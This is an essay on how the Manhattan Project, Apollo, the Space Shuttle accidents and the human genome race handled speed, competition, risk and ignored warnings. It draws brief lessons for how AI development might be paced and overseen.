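Building two prototypes at once is quicker and cheaper than building one, because the second reduces the chance of being stuck with a bad design from 60 to 36 percent. If each month of delay costs $1 million, the best number to build simultaneously is three. If it costs $10 million, the best number is six. Scherer points out that Nelson left out the cheapest strategy, which is to try designs one at a time, so the advantage of parallel paths is that they save time.

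The bomb project spent heavily to save time. Groves built full-scale factories rather than cheap prototypes, and about two thirds of the money went on construction. The belief that finishing second might mean losing the war justified the expense. Lenfle thinks that with less pressure, the managers would probably have funded more basic research first, and the bomb would have come years later.

A single command made this research risk tolerable because Groves needed only one route to work and did not care which. A scientist who stakes a career on implosion loses if the gun design works instead. When a route failed, Groves lost some money, which he had in abundance, and Oppenheimer could reassign people as the laboratory head does in Kitcher's model, though he moved most of a laboratory rather than three people.

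Hierarchy alone does not explain the project's success. Briggs also headed a hierarchy, and it accomplished very little. Germany spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States did on the bomb, so its leaders were willing to pay for a large, speculative weapon, but they chose a different one. German physicists also measured graphite incorrectly, concluded that it would not work in a reactor, and never found the mistake, much as one bad result ends the search in Zollman's simulations. They then depended on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Groves was also lucky in the people he had. Ord doubts that implosion would have been ready in time without three particular experts, John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky.

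### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer, Teller and other physicists met at Berkeley to discuss bomb designs. Teller noticed that the explosion would be hotter than anything that had ever happened on Earth. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, which would release more heat and ignite the air further out, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hydrogen in the oceans raised a similar worry.

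A fusion fire in the atmosphere can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains more energy from fusion than it loses. The main loss is radiation, because hot electrons give off light that escapes through the transparent air. Teller had made very pessimistic assumptions in his first estimate, and after further calculations the group, including Teller, soon concluded that the fire could not sustain itself.

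Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in 1946, a year after the Trinity test. They deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react about as readily as their size allows. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains fell as low as about 1.6, but only at temperatures that no bomb then under consideration could produce. In a larger fireball, the light would also collide with electrons and carry off still more energy. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started". The physicists added that the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support, and called for further work.

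The best-known figure for the risk comes from a magazine article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. Buck had interviewed Arthur Compton, who led the project's Chicago laboratory and was the person Oppenheimer told about Teller's worry. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculation came out slightly lower. (Horgan, who interviewed the physicist Hans Bethe for Scientific American, gives Buck's figure as one in three million in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, which seems to be a slip.)

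Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, rejected the number, writing in 1976 that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". In an article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reposted in 2020, he compared the bomb with stars, where similar reactions are extremely slow even though conditions favour them more. He had been a little more cautious soon after the war, when, according to *Time*, he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely".

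Bethe was right about the physics, and Compton's number looks more like a threshold for stopping than the result of a calculation. But the people deciding in 1945 also had to consider the chance that they were wrong. Ord gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The Los Alamos scientists assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing, and the explosion was three times as powerful as predicted. Given errors like this, it is hard to see how anyone could have been confident to within three in a million. Even that threshold is less strict than it sounds, because with about 2.3 billion people in the world, it is equivalent to an average of some 7,000 deaths, without counting future generations.

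Almost nobody had a say in this decision. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* describes how Compton and Oppenheimer concluded between themselves that they had to press ahead because of the Germans, while still trying to work out the risk. Secrecy ruled out any outside review, and the physicists who checked the calculation wanted their country to have the bomb. Ord credits them for checking at all, but says that one nation, let alone a handful of its scientists, arguably had no right to decide for everyone whether the check was good enough. This was an extreme hazard externality, since nearly all the people at risk had no part in the project and most lived outside the United States.

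The Germans had the same worry. Hitler's armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise him that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler disliked the idea that the earth might become a glowing star under his rule. If Teller's fear had been correct, a German test could also have destroyed the world, so American restraint alone would not have removed the danger. The Americans could have made everyone safer by sharing the calculation with the enemy, but that would have revealed the project.

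### How the goal outlived its reason

Germany gave up on a full bomb programme in June 1942, three months before Groves took charge of the American one. German leaders expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the labour and materials elsewhere. The Americans did not know this. Ord is surprised that the Allies spied so little on the German project before they landed in France in 1944. The United States did about half of its spending on the bomb that year, about two years after Germany had dropped out of the race that justified it.

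Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, had persuaded himself that the Allies needed a bomb only to deter a German one, by his own account quoted in *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005). The Independent reports that he then heard an American general say the real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. He carried on, unhappily, because the Germans might still find a shortcut to a bomb. In late 1944 he learned that they had stopped long before, and he resigned. According to the Pugwash history blog's *Rotblat* (2009), the security services had a file accusing him of being a spy, and the project forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

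Rotblat was the only scientist who left on moral grounds. He thought the others stayed largely out of inertia, since people who had come so far wanted to see whether the bomb would work. Some also hoped it would end the war with Japan, which had become the project's new goal. That goal mattered, because an invasion of Japan might have killed many more people than the bombs did. But many scientists had joined for a different goal, and nobody asked them whether they wanted to continue.

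Those who objected had to go through the chain of command. In June 1945 a committee of Chicago scientists under James Franck, with Szilárd as a leading member, sent the secretary of war a report that warned of an arms race and proposed demonstrating the bomb before using it on people. A panel of four senior physicists, including Oppenheimer and Compton, reluctantly concluded that no demonstration would make Japan surrender. On July 17 Szilárd and 69 others petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first been told the full surrender terms and given a chance to accept them. The petition went through James Byrnes, the incoming secretary of state, who opposed it, and it never reached Truman. Ord says its main effect was that Groves acted against Szilárd and fired many of the signatories.

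Byrnes had earlier told Szilárd that the government had spent $2 billion and that Congress would want to know what it had got for the money. Ord calls this a terrible reason to bomb civilians. Paying for every route at once had made the project expensive, and the expense then became an argument for using the bomb, though that argument may not have decided anything.

### Was there a race?

In *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield (2022) writes that scientists who hated the idea of nuclear weapons helped to create them because they believed they were racing Hitler. Germany had dropped out of the race, so Belfield argues that the main effect of their work was to bring the bomb into the world earlier, perhaps by a decade. If it had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, the great powers might have found it easier to agree on controls.

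Belfield's second case is the missile gap. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the first satellite. American intelligence soon predicted that the Soviets would have several hundred such missiles, perhaps as early as 1959, which might let them destroy most American bombers in a surprise attack. Daniel Ellsberg and colleagues at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, worked seventy-hour weeks on the problem. Some of the younger ones did not join the pension plan because they didn't expect to live long enough to draw it. In June 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet total at four missiles, while the United States had about forty. In Belfield's view, the scare brought the missile build-up forward by around five years.

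Several readers replied to Belfield that this is hindsight. In 1942 nobody in Washington could rule out a German bomb, and being wrong would have meant a Nazi monopoly on nuclear weapons. Ord also thinks that racing was reasonable at the time, because Germany had shown more political commitment early on and had the industry to build a bomb. Belfield accepts that the builders were "arguably right, ex ante". Another reader objected to the choice of cases, since governments also underestimate their rivals. American officials expected the Soviets to need about ten years to build a bomb, but the Soviets took four. Belfield answers that he meant to give a warning and did not claim that races are usually mistaken.

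The reply justifies starting the project, but it is a weaker defence of continuing it. A serious effort to find out what the Germans were doing would have cost very little compared with Oak Ridge, and might have shown by 1943 that the danger was much smaller than the scientists feared. But better information might not have been enough to stop the project. Both the bomb project in 1944 and the missile build-up in 1961 continued after the facts were known.

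### How far the comparison with AI goes

The comparison between the Manhattan Project and AI development is weakest in how clearly the goal can be defined and tested, though people who propose a "Manhattan Project for AI" are usually thinking of the money and speed. By 1942 physicists knew roughly what they had to build, and the Trinity test showed within seconds whether it worked. No single test can show that an AI system is safe, or that AI research has reached its goal. This would make it much harder for a commander to decide which routes to drop.

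Groves also had only one customer, the US government, and no unfinished version of the bomb to sell. AI companies sell each version of their models while they work on the next, so if they pause, they lose revenue and customers as well as their place in the race. The bomb project had no sales to lose, but it still continued in 1944 and 1945, which suggests that a government project would not find it easier to stop.

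Secrecy probably works less well for AI than it did for the bomb, and it did not work very well then. Soviet spies obtained thousands of pages of documents, which may have saved their country one or two years. Ord infers that even if an AI lab were as secure as Los Alamos, its key ideas would reach rivals within about two months to two years. A lab that plans to get ahead first and then use the extra time for safety may therefore not have that time.

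Parallel paths carry over better to AI, but their effect on hazard depends on what they are for. If a government funds five routes to more capable AI, it raises the chance that one works but also makes the dangers arrive sooner. If it funds five approaches to controlling such systems, it reduces both the research risk and the hazard. It would have to accept, as Groves did, that most of the money might go to approaches that fail.

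## Apollo and the Space Shuttle: how a deadline and a chain of command handle warnings

Unlike Groves's bomb project, the Apollo programme, which landed Americans on the Moon in 1969, had a deadline from the start. It also settled on one route early, whereas Groves paid for several because he didn't know which would be quickest. In May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first person into orbit, President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to fund a Moon landing before the end of the decade. The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) then had 15 minutes of experience with human spaceflight, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the official inquiry into a much later accident.

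### What the deadline decided

The deadline first settled the argument over NASA's funding. The agency's share of federal spending rose from under 1 percent in 1961 to about 4.4 percent in 1966, then fell back to about 1 percent by the mid-1970s, after the landings ended.

It also helped to settle how to get there. NASA could send one enormous rocket straight to the Moon, assemble a ship in Earth orbit from several launches, or leave the main ship circling the Moon while a small lander went down and came back. John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley center, favoured the small lander, an approach called lunar-orbit rendezvous. In November 1961 he went over the heads of several managers and wrote directly to NASA's associate administrator. Wernher von Braun, whose Marshall center built the rockets, had preferred Earth orbit, but he changed his mind in June 1962, largely because he thought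 Houbolt's method had the best chance of meeting the date. It reduced the research risk and added a hazard for the crew, since a failed rendezvous near the Moon would leave two astronauts with no way home. (Landing a much larger ship would have had dangers of its own.)

George Mueller, who took over human spaceflight in 1963, decided to test the whole Saturn V Moon rocket at once. Von Braun's engineers were used to adding one live stage at a time, which would have taken too long. The first Saturn V flew successfully in November 1967. On the second flight, in April 1968, two engines shut down early and another failed to restart in orbit. Engineers found the causes and tested their repairs on the ground, and in December NASA sent three astronauts around the Moon on the third Saturn V.

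### The Apollo 1 fire

On January 27, 1967, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown on the launch pad, in a sealed cabin full of pure oxygen. A fire broke out, probably because of faulty wiring, and killed all three. The inner hatch opened inwards, so the rising pressure held it shut. Even in normal conditions, the crew would have needed at least 90 seconds to get out.

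NASA's review board found that nobody had classified the test as hazardous, because the rocket held no fuel. Its formal findings dealt with design, workmanship and management more than with the deadline, but they include signs of hurry. The contractor, North American Aviation, had delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering changes unfinished, and NASA ordered another 623 after delivery. Gene Kranz, a flight director, recalled telling his staff after the fire that they had all been too keen on the schedule.

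There had been warnings. Apollo's programme director had complained in 1965 about North American's poor work. In September 1966 an executive at General Electric warned Joseph Shea, who managed the spacecraft, about fire, and argued that NASA should not be reassured because earlier spacecraft had used pure oxygen safely. Shea had already told North American to remove flammable material, but a lot of it was still there in January. So the fire warning did reach someone senior enough to stop the work, but he underestimated it.

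After the fire, NASA flew no crews for 20 months. It fitted a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, replaced flammable materials, and added nitrogen to the cabin air on the launch pad. George Low replaced Shea and set up a board that had to approve every design change. Apollo still landed astronauts on the Moon five months before Kennedy's deadline.

A strong hierarchy can therefore stop and make repairs, even with a famous deadline approaching. But stopping was easier in this case because three deaths had made the danger undeniable, nearly three years remained, and uncrewed test flights could continue in the meantime. It is much harder to stop because of a warning that might be wrong.

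### What the engineers knew about the seals

The Space Shuttle was a reusable spacecraft that first flew in 1981. NASA declared it operational after four flights, though it was still experimental. Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift it. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built them in segments and sealed the joints between segments with pairs of rubber rings called O-rings. The second ring was supposed to hold if the first failed. On January 28, 1986, hot gas leaked through a joint in the right booster of the shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch. All seven people on board died.

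The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the rings at all, but engineers found erosion after several flights. In January 1985 a shuttle launched after three unusually cold nights, with its rings at about 53°F (12°C). Gas got past the first ring and left jet-black grease around almost a third of one joint. That October there was a smaller leak on a flight at 75°F, so cold was not the only cause. Thiokol's engineers had been trying since that October to get data on how cold affected the rubber.

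The 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA had classed the joint since 1982 as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985 Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, put a formal constraint on further launches because of the erosion, then waived it six times in a row. The officials above him who approved launches did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

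### The night before the launch

The forecast for launch time was about 26°F, far colder than on any earlier flight. Thiokol's engineers raised their concern in a first conference call at 5:45 p.m. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, thought they were recommending a delay and suggested telling Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought they had only raised questions that needed looking into, and decided not to tell Aldrich.

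A second call began at 8:45 p.m. with 34 participants. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, explained that a cold ring would be harder and might seal too slowly. When someone asked him to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't. Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, then recommended against launching below 53°F.

George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might keep the shuttle from flying until April. Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued again for a delay until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management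 hat. Four managers then decided to recommend launching, although according to Boisjoly no engineer had spoken in favour of it.

When Thiokol rejoined the call, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered. At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy phoned Aldrich to say that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters. He did not mention the seals, because he considered the matter resolved at his level. Aldrich and three other senior officials, including the launch director, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known.

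Lund told the commission that he had always had to show Marshall that the boosters were ready to fly. That evening he was trying to prove that they would not work, and he noticed the change only days later. He could not have proved it, because most of the joints did hold. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that the two boosters had six such joints and that five held even on the flight that killed the crew. An engineer who claimed to know that a given joint would fail would probably have been wrong. Brian Russell, another Thiokol manager on the call, says in The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger lingering guilt and lessons learned* that he and his colleagues were claiming only that the risk was significantly higher.

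### One in 100 or one in 100,000

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. A safety officer counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

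NASA answered that it relied on engineering judgment instead of numerical probabilities for crewed flight. It had done so since Apollo, when it stopped calculating the odds because the results looked bad enough to harm the programme. Feynman replied that, if so, it was odd that NASA's managers and engineers disagreed about the risk by a factor of a thousand.

Managers took comfort from 24 successful flights. The table assumes the same risk on every flight and shows how little they could learn from that record. Its last column covers all 135 shuttle flights through the program's end in 2011.

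| Chance of loss per flight | Chance that the first 24 flights all succeed | Chance of at least two losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 79% | 39% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% | about one in a million |

Even if the engineers' estimate of the risk was right, 24 successes in a row were likely. Two shuttles were eventually lost, which is close to the number expected from the engineers' estimate and would be almost impossible if the managers' estimate were right.

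Feynman also criticised how managers interpreted the damage. On one flight, gas had eroded a third of a ring's radius. Tests showed that a ring could lose three times as much and still seal, so officials spoke of a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that a bridge has no safety factor if one of its beams cracks a third of the way through, because the beam should not have cracked. Without knowing why the erosion varied, nobody could rule out three times as much on the next flight.

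### Did managers knowingly gamble?

The simplest explanation of the accident is that managers knew the danger and took a chance. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission's view was that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Knowingly gambling with seven lives is a different failing from misjudging the risk.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who published a long study of the launch in 1996, thinks they misjudged it. In her account in *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006), NASA accepted one anomaly in the O-rings, then more and more of them, until flying with damaged rings was routine. She calls this process the normalization of deviance. The first erosion broke the design rules, but engineers analysed it and concluded that the joint could tolerate it. They then expected similar damage on later flights, and when the damage was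 slightly worse, they widened the range they considered normal. Flights with little or no damage in between made it look as if the engineers had the problem under control.

Vaughan adds in *System Effects* that this could happen without managers hiding anything. Senior officials depended on the project's own analysis, which became shorter and more reassuring on its way up, a problem she calls structural secrecy. Aldrich reviewed the reports he had received and found figures for the erosion in an early one, but in later ones only statements that it had happened again and was of no concern.

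Several facts support her. NASA grounded the shuttle when it found a clear danger, such as a cracked fuel duct, which gamblers would not do. Boisjoly's own chart that night included his reasons for having been comfortable with flights in normal temperatures. And Hardy said he would not overrule Thiokol.

Vaughan's account fits the years before the launch better than the last evening. The forecast was outside what had become normal, and the engineers said so. A belief that erosion was harmless explains why Mulloy found their case weak, but not why Thiokol's managers overruled their own staff once NASA objected. The commission concluded that they did this to accommodate a major customer. Newswise's *Space Shuttle NASA Expert Author of Challenger Disaster Book* reports Vaughan's view that the launch was an inevitable mistake. That seems too strong, since Hardy's promise meant that Thiokol could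 have prevented the launch by sticking to its first answer.

Feynman compared the launches to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little evidence that the next is safe. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that this comparison relies on hindsight, because someone who plays roulette knows that the gun may go off. Both points hold, because people at NASA did not see the launches as that kind of gamble, but their inference from past success was still bad.

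The board's report is not independent support for Vaughan, because she joined the board's staff and, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), largely wrote the chapter that compares the two accidents. She had also predicted a second accident in her 1996 book, but this is weak evidence. At the engineers' estimate of a 1 in 100 chance of loss per flight, the chance of losing at least one shuttle in the 88 flights after *Challenger* was 59 percent. Better evidence for her view is that other managers made similar mistakes after NASA transferred or retired those responsible for *Challenger*.

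### Columbia and the reforms that did not last

On January 16, 2003, about 82 seconds after the shuttle *Columbia* launched, a large piece of foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing at roughly 500 miles per hour. Foam was not supposed to come off, but it had done so for years, and managers treated the damage as something to repair between flights. After a bad foam strike in October 2002, they postponed the deadline for a fix until after *Columbia*'s flight.

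Engineers wanted military satellites to photograph the wing. The board counted three requests for pictures and at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage, according to text reproduced by Spaceflight Now. Managers cancelled the first request and apologised to the Defense Department because the engineers had not gone through proper channels. They asked the engineers to show a "mandatory need" for pictures, which was impossible without the pictures. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, believed foam was a maintenance issue. She was also due to manage the launch of the next flight, which the foam problem might delay. On February 1 hot gas entered the damaged wing as *Columbia* returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died. The board thought NASA might have been able to rescue them with another shuttle if it had recognised the damage early.

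NASA had acted on the *Challenger* inquiry. It stopped flying the shuttle for 32 months, redesigned the joint, and let engineers take part in all the launch reviews. It also created a headquarters safety office, but did not give it the direct authority over safety that the commission had recommended. Each space center kept its own safety staff, funded by the programmes they were checking. The shuttle's budget then lost 40 percent of its purchasing power in a decade, while managers tried to keep to a schedule for building the International Space Station. Vaughan argues that the *Challenger* inquiry had blamed middle managers and procedures and largely overlooked the White House and Congress, which set the budgets.

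In 1986 a fixed group followed a formal procedure for a few hours, whereas in 2003 engineers at several centers exchanged emails and formed their own working groups over many days. This looser process produced more discussion, but the decision still belonged to a few managers who had already made up their minds. No safety representative took part in the 1986 call, and those who attended the 2003 meetings agreed with what they heard.

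### Who hears a warning, and who has to prove it

One warning did reach Aldrich on the morning of the *Challenger* launch. Thick ice had formed on the launch pad, and Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, told him it could not assure him that it was safe to fly. Aldrich took this as a reservation, not an objection, and went ahead. The ice played no part in the accident, but the commission criticised NASA for again appearing to require proof that a launch was unsafe. It also found Rockwell's advice ambiguous. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reports that the commission's chairman, William Rogers, complained about the "maybes" and wanted people to have to take a stand, with a record kept. That would help when managers pretend not to have heard an objection or really haven't heard it, but it might also silence an engineer like Boisjoly, who has good reason to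 worry but no figures.

Warnings can also go around the chain of command, as Houbolt's letter did. Before the *Challenger* launch, NASA had asked everyone on the management team to call if a problem arose, but nobody called Aldrich about the seals. Houbolt's message was easier to deliver than Boisjoly's, because Houbolt offered his superiors a way to meet their deadline, while Boisjoly asked his to miss one.

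Senior managers can't examine every worry, and Mulloy was right that his level handled many problems that Aldrich never saw. If any doubt could stop a launch, an experimental vehicle would never fly. The standard of proof should therefore depend on how much harm would come from launching when it is unsafe and from delaying needlessly. Recovering from the *Challenger* accident cost about $12 billion. Suppose a day's delay would have cost $10 million. Waiting would then have been worthwhile if it removed more than a 1 in 1,200 chance of losing the shuttle, even without counting the seven lives. If a 53°F limit had grounded the shuttle until April at a cost of $1 billion, the threshold would have been 1 in 12. Mulloy was arguing about the delay until April, but the decision that night was closer to the one-day delay, since Thiokol had initially suggested waiting only until the afternoon.

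With either threshold, Boisjoly would have had to show only that the cold made a disaster somewhat more likely. Someone would still have had to judge whether the evidence met the threshold, and in both accidents that person was also responsible for the schedule. This is why the commission had wanted a safety office with its own authority. The safety cases that OpenAI proposes for AI training would likewise put the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed, but they would need a judge who is not responsible for the release date.

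## The race to read the human genome, and what racing does to quality

The shuttle's managers were hurrying to keep a schedule, though they had no close rival. The scientists who set out to read the human genome did face a rival, starting in the eighth year of their project. The genome is the complete DNA of a human cell, a text of about three billion chemical letters. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a planned budget of about $200 million a year for 15 years. Its scientists shared the goal of producing a reference copy of the whole text by 2005.

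Laboratories in the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Japan and later China worked on the project, and nobody commanded them as Groves had commanded the bomb project. But the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, together paid for 90 percent of the human sequencing, so they could set conditions.

### The Bermuda rule

In February 1996, with about 99 percent of the genome still unread, some 50 scientists and officials met in Bermuda to coordinate the work. John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who were sequencing the genome of a nematode worm, proposed that every large laboratory automatically put each unbroken stretch of more than 1,000 letters online as soon as it had one, preferably every day. Biologists normally kept their data until they published a paper, and the project's earlier rule had let them keep it for six months.

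*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the idea of daily release to the worm researchers, who had long shared unpublished data to catch errors and avoid duplicating work. Daily release also exposed laggards. Elbert Branscomb, who directed a US genome institute, later called this "punishment by public humiliation". Patents were another reason for daily release. In 1991 the NIH applied for patents on gene fragments that its scientists Craig Venter and Mark Adams had sequenced. The patent office rejected the applications, but companies were soon seeking similar patents. Participants at the Bermuda meeting declared that a sequence should not be patentable without evidence of what it did.

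The critics worried mostly about quality. One participant said that colleagues disliked "baring their soul on a nightly basis", because everybody would see when something had gone wrong. Maynard Olson, who favoured open data, boycotted the meeting. He thought a laboratory needed more than 24 hours just to find out whether its machine was running properly. Venter and Adams, who had moved to a research institute in Maryland, objected in *Science* to making every laboratory release unreviewed data each night. Sulston answered that the daily data were only preliminary. The finished sequence still had to be 99.99 percent accurate.

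The rule held because laboratories that rejected it faced exclusion. In *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project*, Morgan (2011), who helped to run the project for the Wellcome Trust, recalls that laboratories had to accept the rule to stay in the "club", and describes some groups' misgivings as unfounded. Germany, France and Japan had to make exceptions to their own policies on publicly funded data. But the threat of exclusion could not constrain anyone who was willing to leave.

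### Celera's challenge

In May 1998 Venter and the company that made the leading sequencing machines announced a new firm, soon named Celera, to read the human genome in three years for about $300 million.

Celera planned to save time by skipping the public laboratories' first step, which was to break the genome into large overlapping pieces and work out where each piece belonged. The laboratories then cut up one piece at a time, read the fragments and reassembled them. Celera would break up the whole genome at once, read millions of fragments and use a computer to work out their order from the overlaps. This method, whole-genome shotgun sequencing, is quicker, but human DNA is full of repeats, so a fragment may seem to fit in many places. Venter's team had used the method successfully in 1995 on a bacterium, whose genome is more than a thousand times smaller than a human's.

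The Wellcome Trust roughly doubled its funding within days. Later in 1998 the public project moved its finishing date from 2005 to 2003 and added a rough draft, due in 2001. In March 1999 it brought the draft forward to the spring of 2000. On June 26, 2000, President Bill Clinton appeared at the White House with Venter and Francis Collins, who led the NIH's part of the project, and announced that both teams had a first version, although neither had finished. The teams published separately in February 2001. The public project declared its sequence complete in April 2003, although it covered only about 92 percent of the genome.

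### What the competition achieved

The two sides still describe these events differently. In Morgan's account, Venter "broke ranks" to sell the sequence and patent genes. Venter presented Celera as a cheaper and faster way to do what the public project was doing too slowly, with investors bearing the risk. In 2002, leaders of the public project argued that Celera had relied too heavily on their data for its result to show that the shotgun method worked on a human genome. Celera's scientists replied that they had cut the public data into small fragments before using it, and that the method had worked.

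The public project finished two years early, but competition from Celera was not the only reason. Sulston and Waterston already believed in 1995 that they could finish before 2005 with ordinary improvements to existing methods. The draft is a clearer effect of the competition, because the public project added it to its plan only after Celera appeared, and a few months later moved up its deadline. Competition also led to a trial of the shotgun method, which the public laboratories had declined to try but later used for much of the mouse genome. In Kitcher's model, Venter was the scientist who leaves the crowded method because he privately rates the other one more highly.

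The race produced a draft with about 150,000 gaps, which was missing around a tenth of the part of the genome that holds most of the genes. The public project filled most of these gaps over the next three years. Access to Celera's data caused a longer dispute. *Science* published Celera's paper although the company kept the sequence on its own website, where academics could download only a limited amount for free each week. The economist Heidi Williams later compared genes that only Celera had sequenced with genes that were already public. Celera's restrictions lasted two years at most, but they seem to have reduced later research and product development on the Celera genes by 20 to 30 percent.

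### How open data changed the prize

Celera's main product was access to information that others did not have. Suppose customers would pay $100 million a year for the genome while Celera alone had it. A two-year lead over the public project would be worth $200 million, and a six-month lead only $50 million. Every stretch of DNA that a public laboratory put online also became harder to patent. The public project could therefore reduce Celera's potential earnings without finishing first. Celera's shares fell sharply in March 2000, when Clinton and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, jointly praised the release of human DNA data into the public domain. The company eventually deposited its sequence in GenBank, the public database.

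Inside the public project, the rule left little reason to hoard data, since no laboratory got to use its own sequence first. But the rule did not bind Celera, which could download the public data every night and combine them with its own, while the public laboratories could not use Celera's. In theory, publishing everything immediately can make a race closer, because it lets whoever is behind catch up. The rule's supporters wanted it partly to prevent a scramble for patents, but it also gave the public project a reason to hurry, because a rough sequence online protected more of the genome from patents than a perfect one still in preparation. This may have encouraged the project to publish a draft first.

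### Measuring haste in protein research

Nobody can rerun the genome project without Celera, so the case can't show how much racing lowers quality in general. Measuring that requires many races with the same measure of quality. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, found them in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A scientist grows crystals of a protein, fires X-rays at them and fits a model to the pattern they produce. Journals require her to upload the model to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records the dates and scores every model the same way.

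The two economists studied 20,434 proteins whose structure someone had solved for the first time. They needed four measures:

- **Potential** is how many citations a paper on the protein could expect, relative to others. A statistical model predicted this from facts known beforehand, such as the species and how many papers already discussed the protein. The predictions explain about 18 percent of the variation in actual citations.
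- **Competition** is whether a second team had already uploaded the same or a very similar protein when the first team's structure became public.
- **Speed** is the time between collecting the X-ray data and uploading the model. It leaves out the months that a scientist may spend growing crystals.
- **Quality** combines the sharpness of the X-ray data, how well the model fits data that the scientist had set aside as a check, and how many of its bond angles are implausible.

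They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th. Outside the publicly funded centres described below, the high-potential proteins, which other scientists most wanted to know about, were over 60 percent more likely to be in a race. Scientists finished their structures about two and a half months sooner, on projects that took nearly two years, and the structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. A drop of that size would move a typical structure from the middle of the ranking to about the bottom quarter.

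Individual scientists also did worse work on their more promising proteins, so careless scientists choosing promising proteins cannot explain the whole result. Those proteins might also be harder to solve, but adjusting for the size of the molecule, which predicts difficulty well, reduced the effect by only a tenth. Kinds of difficulty that size doesn't capture could still contribute to the effect.

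### Centres with less reason to race

To deal with this problem, Hill and Stein used publicly funded centres whose task was to solve a wide variety of proteins and share the results. The centres' scientists had less to gain from being first, and only 19 percent of their structures appeared in a journal article, compared with 83 percent of everyone else's. If important proteins are harder to solve, they should be harder for the centres too, so any additional fall in quality among other scientists is more likely to come from competition.

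The two groups did work of about equal quality on low-potential proteins. As potential rose, quality fell in both groups, but it fell much further among the scientists competing for credit. These scientists also spent less time on promising proteins, while the centres spent slightly more. Hill and Stein conclude that competition shortened the work on high-potential proteins by over four months and lowered its quality by 0.4 standard deviations, a little over half of the original gap. The rest of the gap could be because high-potential proteins are harder to work on, or because the centres competed somewhat with each other.

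The comparison assumes that the two groups would otherwise have done equally well on important proteins. That might be wrong if, say, the centres had better equipment for the difficult ones. The centres were much faster on average, mainly because they rarely wrote papers, so taking longer does not explain why their work was better.

A survey experiment also supports the finding. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Those told that a rival was almost certainly working on the same thing expected to submit in 11 months, while those told that a rival was unlikely expected to take 17. The first group planned only about 3 percent fewer checks. Either most of the time saved would come from elsewhere, or scientists don't like to admit skipping checks. The effects were mostly in the same direction among more than 8,000 researchers in structural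 biology and other sciences.

### The cost of repair

A blurred structure can still show roughly what a protein does. Designing a drug to fit the protein takes more detail, and by one common standard about 35 percent of the structures from outside the centres were not sharp enough for that. Later work has closed about three quarters of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attribute to racing, but the first improvement took 3.1 years on average.

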